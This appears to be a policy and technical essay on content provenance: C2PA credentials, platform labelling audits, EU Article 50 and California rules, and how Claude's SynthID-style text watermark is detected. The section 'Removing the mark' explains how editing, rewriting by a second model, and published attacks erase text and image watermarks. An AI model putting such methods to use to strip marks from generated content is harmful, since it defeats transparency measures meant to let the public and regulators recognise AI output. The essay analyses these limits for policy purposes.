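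Their other main proposal is a way to recover lost manifests. The signer hides a watermark containing a short identifier in the picture and keeps a copy of the manifest elsewhere. If a website removes the manifest, a validator can read the identifier and retrieve the copy. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a safeguard against moving a watermark to a different picture. The manifest also holds a fingerprint, a value computed from how the picture looks, which the validator compares with the picture it is checking. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* promotes combining the manifest, watermark and fingerprint.

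Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. For example, a soldier accused of a war crime would benefit if a genuine photograph of it carried an AI label. To limit the confusion, they recommend that validators show where someone edited a picture, with a thumbnail of the earlier version if possible. They also recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals to forensic investigators. They acknowledge that people may then distrust genuine pictures with no credential, which would include most photographs from older cameras.

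A credential and a watermark can contradict each other even when each passes its own check. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced AI-generated images with a watermark identifying them as AI-generated and a valid manifest that recorded only a human edit. They did not have to break any cryptography, because C2PA does not require signers to disclose that AI made an image. When they checked the manifest and the watermark together, they classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including some they had compressed or cropped. A newspaper would find this harder, because the researchers had inserted the watermarks themselves and knew what to look for.

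Such a contradiction doesn't show which signal is wrong. The signer may have concealed the use of AI, or someone may have copied a watermark onto a genuine photograph. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* sensibly treats the contradiction as a reason to investigate.

### What social platforms do with credentials

Most people see pictures and videos on social platforms and will never open a validator, so whether a credential reaches them depends on what the platform does with the file. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports a test with a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. All eight platforms removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description viewers had to click to open.

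Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test at about the same time and found labels on 169 of 516 AI-generated posts. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, conceded that platforms were inconsistent and that many read the credentials without showing them to users. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

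In the most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) posted 17 images and videos from ten AI tools to four platforms on 21 September 2026. They left out combinations that a platform or tool did not support. A day later, 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) had an automatic label.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
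|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | not tested |

The September sample is small and includes more tools, so the two columns are not directly comparable, but Instagram's rise is too large to dismiss. Of the 17 files, 15 contained machine-readable signs of AI, so missing marks explain few of the failures. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July (C2PA, 2026) but labelled neither of the two files from OpenAI, whose tools attach credentials. YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, but missed the one OpenAI video in the September test.

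Platforms labelled ordinary posts less reliably than the test uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues sampled 500 posts. Among those they had found by searching for words such as "flood" and "war", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which platforms had labelled 14. The people who post such videos may have removed the credentials first, or used tools that attach none.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their test files again where they could, and found that most of the original provenance signals were gone. TikTok consistently added its own C2PA data to the files it had labelled, and YouTube sometimes did the same. The signals that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools can read generally survived, which supports Microsoft's view that a watermark can outlast a manifest.

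All of these audits used AI-generated files. The news photographer, by contrast, wants to show that her picture of the crash is genuine. Her camera attached a manifest but no watermark, so if a platform removes the manifest, a validator has no identifier for finding another copy of it. Her followers would then see a picture without a credential, as they would with a fake from a tool that attaches none.

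## Generated content: should the law require watermarks and labels?

A screenshot of a picture doesn't keep the content credential, and a paragraph pasted into an email never had one. Supporters of compulsory marking therefore want AI-generated content to carry a mark in the pixels or the wording itself. They also argue that only a law will get every company to add one, because a company that marks its output while its rivals don't may lose customers. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had held back a working text watermark for about a year. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users had said they would use the chatbot less if it marked text and a rival did not.

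Critics think watermarks and labels are less useful than they seem. Someone who wants to deceive can remove the mark or use a model that never adds one, while an honest person who had a chatbot tidy up her own writing may have to explain why a detector flagged it.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to add a machine-readable mark to text, images, audio or video that their systems generate or alter. Providers must also give people a way to detect the mark. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use such systems, to disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters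 of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark for this, because people must be able to notice the label without special tools.

Suppose a press officer at a town council has to announce that the tap water is unsafe. If she writes the notice and a chatbot corrects her commas, the chatbot's provider does not have to mark the result. The same is true if the chatbot translates her notice into Polish, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat translation as a minor alteration. If she types three bullet points and the chatbot writes the notice, the provider must mark it. The council must then label it as well, unless someone who knows the subject reviews the substance, not just the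 spelling, and the council takes editorial responsibility.

The marking requirement exempts source code, single words, image captions and some technical documents that stay inside a company. Film-makers and satirists must disclose their deepfakes, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

Other limits undermine the law's purpose more. People who use AI for purely personal reasons have no duty to label anything, and the European Commission gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. The system that produced the deepfake must still mark it, but social platforms count as neither providers nor deployers when they only pass on other people's content. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks, which is a weak remedy because they often remove credentials. The article also covers AI systems but not models on their own, so a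 developer who publishes only weights does not have to build in a watermark.

The duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

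Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to give companies an accepted way of complying. It calls for two layers of marking on images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs: signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Microsoft recommends a similar approach. Under the Code, plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata, and text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words) doesn't need one.

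Some of the Code's less noticed terms are useful for keeping records. Anyone who checks a file can ask for a signed result that includes a hash of the file and the time of the check. A newspaper could keep this result, just as the detective kept her hash of the security video. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still reads old marks. If the company closes down, it must hand the detector to the authorities.

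About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026), and 266 by 18 November. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Midjourney or DeepSeek. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the same law and persuade the authorities that its own method is good enough.

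### What American law requires

The United States has no comparable federal duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to study ways of labelling synthetic content and tracking its provenance, and to write guidance. It also called for rules on how federal agencies should label and authenticate their own content, but it did not require companies to watermark anything. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published its survey of the available methods, which is still useful to engineers but is not legally binding.

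Trump's 2025 AI orders did not replace it with a requirement to mark generated content. One of them, signed in December, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

California has the most important state law on marking. Its AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the European rules, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes. Providers with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, offer users a visible label, and give the public a free tool for checking content. The Act does not cover text. A 2025 amendment is stricter on platforms than Article 50 because it forbids large platforms, from January 2027, from knowingly stripping standard provenance data when they can avoid it.

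Americans will get marked text anyway. Anthropic has applied its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to Europe.

### How a model marks its own words

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then drawing one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey", where either word would do. Watermarking uses a secret key and the previous few words to make the choice, instead of an ordinary random number. The result still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the key's choices more often than they would by chance.

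Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of a die. The game feels the same to the players, but someone who knows pi and has a list of the moves can work out that they used pi.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. In DeepMind's design, the model draws a batch of candidates for the next word from its own probabilities, so a likely word can appear many times and an absurd one almost never appears. The key and the preceding words determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The algorithm then compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. It repeats this with fresh scores until one word remains. If every candidate is the same word, as when a sentence has reached "Isaac Newton's *Principia*" and only "Mathematica" fits, the watermark cannot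 affect the choice.

An earlier DeepMind test found no evidence for some users' objection that any interference with a model's word choices must make its writing worse. DeepMind served about 20 million marked and unmarked answers to users of its Gemini chatbot and compared how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The rates differed by at most about 0.02 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Human raters who compared answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. Thumbs ratings might miss some harm, for example to poetry, but a test that large should have detected a loss that ordinary users cared about. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, accepts that quality can suffer in very short texts. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that she and the other drafters set the 200-token threshold for this reason, after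 discussions with the major providers.

### 120 hits in 200 words

A simplified detector shows why length matters so much. Real detectors take many scores from each word and do better. Anthropic has not published its settings.

Suppose the key gives every word in a text a single score of 0 or 1. If the writer did not use the key, each score is as good as a coin toss, so 200 words should produce about 100 hits. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total usually strays from the average, is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. A text with 120 hits therefore has

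z = (120 − 100) / √50 ≈ 2.8,

meaning that it is 2.8 standard deviations above average. An unmarked text would score that high about 0.2% of the time.

With 30 hits in 50 words, the share is the same, 60%, but z is only about 1.4, and 8% of unmarked texts would score at least that high. With 600 hits in 1,000 words, z is 6.3, and the chance of an unmarked text scoring that high is less than one in a billion.

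Even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would make many mistakes if used on a large scale. If it checked a million 200-word texts written without the model, it would wrongly flag about 2,000 of them. A school that used it to check 500 pieces of homework would, on average, accuse one innocent pupil.

The 0.2% is also easy to misread as the chance that a flagged text was written by a person. Suppose 10,000 marked texts, averaging 120 hits each, are mixed in with the million human ones. About half the marked texts, 5,000, will reach 120 hits and be flagged, along with the 2,000 false alarms, so two in seven flagged texts would be by people. Raising the threshold to 130 hits would cut the false alarms to about a dozen, but the detector would then miss more than nine in ten of the marked texts.

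Watermarks are harder still to detect in factual writing. Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) illustrates the problem with a 55-word paragraph in which only eight words could easily have been different. Seven of the eight match the key in the marked version, compared with four in the ordinary version. But the simplified detector cannot identify those eight words, so it scores all 55. The other 47 would match about half the time by chance, bringing the total to about 31 matches, where 27 or 28 would be normal. Roughly one unmarked paragraph in five would score at least as high.

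### Removing the mark

Editing weakens a text watermark quickly because each word's score depends on the words before it. Suppose the simplified key uses the previous four words. Changing one word then randomizes its own score and the next four. If an editor changes every tenth word, half of the scores become random, and the expected hits in a 200-word text fall from 120 to 110, too few to distinguish reliably from chance. A 1,000-word text edited the same way would still have a z of about 3.2.

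Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, and adds that one can then argue about whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair reply if a person did the rewriting, but a second model that adds no watermark can rewrite the text in a few seconds, and the result is still AI-generated.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that this weakness is general. It calls a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot erase it without seriously damaging the quality of the output, and shows that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can tell whether an altered text is still a good answer to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and that enough of these changes in a row can turn the original into almost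 any other good answer.

With these abilities, she changes a phrase, keeps the change if the text is still good, and repeats until she has something close to a randomly chosen good answer. She doesn't need the key, and she doesn't need to know how the watermark works. To avoid constantly flagging text by people who never used the model, a usable detector can flag only a tiny share of good answers, so it very probably won't flag hers.

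Both assumptions are plausible. A second model can judge quality, and Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. The second assumption is least plausible where few good answers exist, as with a short factual reply, but such a text has little room for a watermark. Zhang and colleagues also carried out the attack on three text watermarks and on image watermarks, and removed them all with only minor loss of quality. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reported that their attack on image watermarks reduced the detection rate of even the most resistant one they tested to 43%.

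Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer may not need to attack the watermark. They control the step at which the model chooses each word, so they can leave the watermark out.

These results mean that a missing mark does not show that a person wrote the text. They weaken the case for Article 50 less, because it requires robustness only "as far as this is technically feasible". Most people who paste a chatbot's answer into a product review will not first run it through a thousand random edits. A researcher with access to the detector could check a million reviews and estimate how many came from Claude, correcting for 2,000 false alarms by subtracting the number she expected. The same detector would be a poor basis for failing one student. Compulsory marking seems worth having for estimates across many texts, provided that schools and employers do not treat it as fit for judging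 individuals.

### What a found mark leaves open

Even a correct detection may not show how much AI contributed to a text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a mark can appear on text that Claude only translated or summarised, and that people may have changed the text since. A detector cannot tell whether Claude wrote a notice or heavily edited someone else's.

European law does not require a mark on the press officer's Polish translation, but Claude adds one anyway because it chose every Polish word. The facts, the order and the advice to boil the water are all hers. A journalist who ran both versions through a detector and found a mark only on the Polish one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about who wrote them. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same problem for companies that use Claude to clean up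 or translate press releases.

Light proofreading causes less trouble, since a few corrected commas are too few changes to carry a detectable watermark. But a heavier edit of a long document could leave one, and there is no clear line between light and heavy editing.

The townspeople can't check either notice. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that most people can't test for Claude's mark. Anthropic lets anyone check a file for a content credential, but so far it offers the text detector only to regulators, journalists, researchers and other approved groups, and to some businesses. The Code allows this restriction while text detection remains unreliable enough to mislead people. The restriction is a sensible precaution given the false alarms, but it is hard to reconcile with a law whose stated aim is to let people distinguish AI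 content for themselves.

Checking is also laborious for people who have access, because each company's detector finds only that company's marks. A journalist who gets no result from Anthropic's detector still doesn't know whether the content came from Gemini or ChatGPT. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use.

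### How readers respond to labels

A visible label avoids the problem of access, but people may read more into it than the deployer meant. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi describe two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as strong as that of labelling a headline false. The second experiment suggested that participants reacted this way because they assumed AI had written the whole article without human supervision.

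The effect is probably tolerable for most news, since readers have some reason to be more careful with text that nobody checked. It is more worrying for the water notice, where the label might lead a resident to distrust the warning and keep drinking tap water. Article 50(4) reduces this risk by exempting properly reviewed text from labelling, which also gives the council a good reason to review the notice.

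Labels may also make people more likely to believe unlabelled content. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when some false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, people rated the false headlines without a warning as more accurate than they otherwise would have. Those warnings were about falsehood, so AI labels may not have the same effect. If they do, a broadcaster that labels its reconstructions will make unlabelled deepfakes a little more believable, including those that private individuals may lawfully post without a label.
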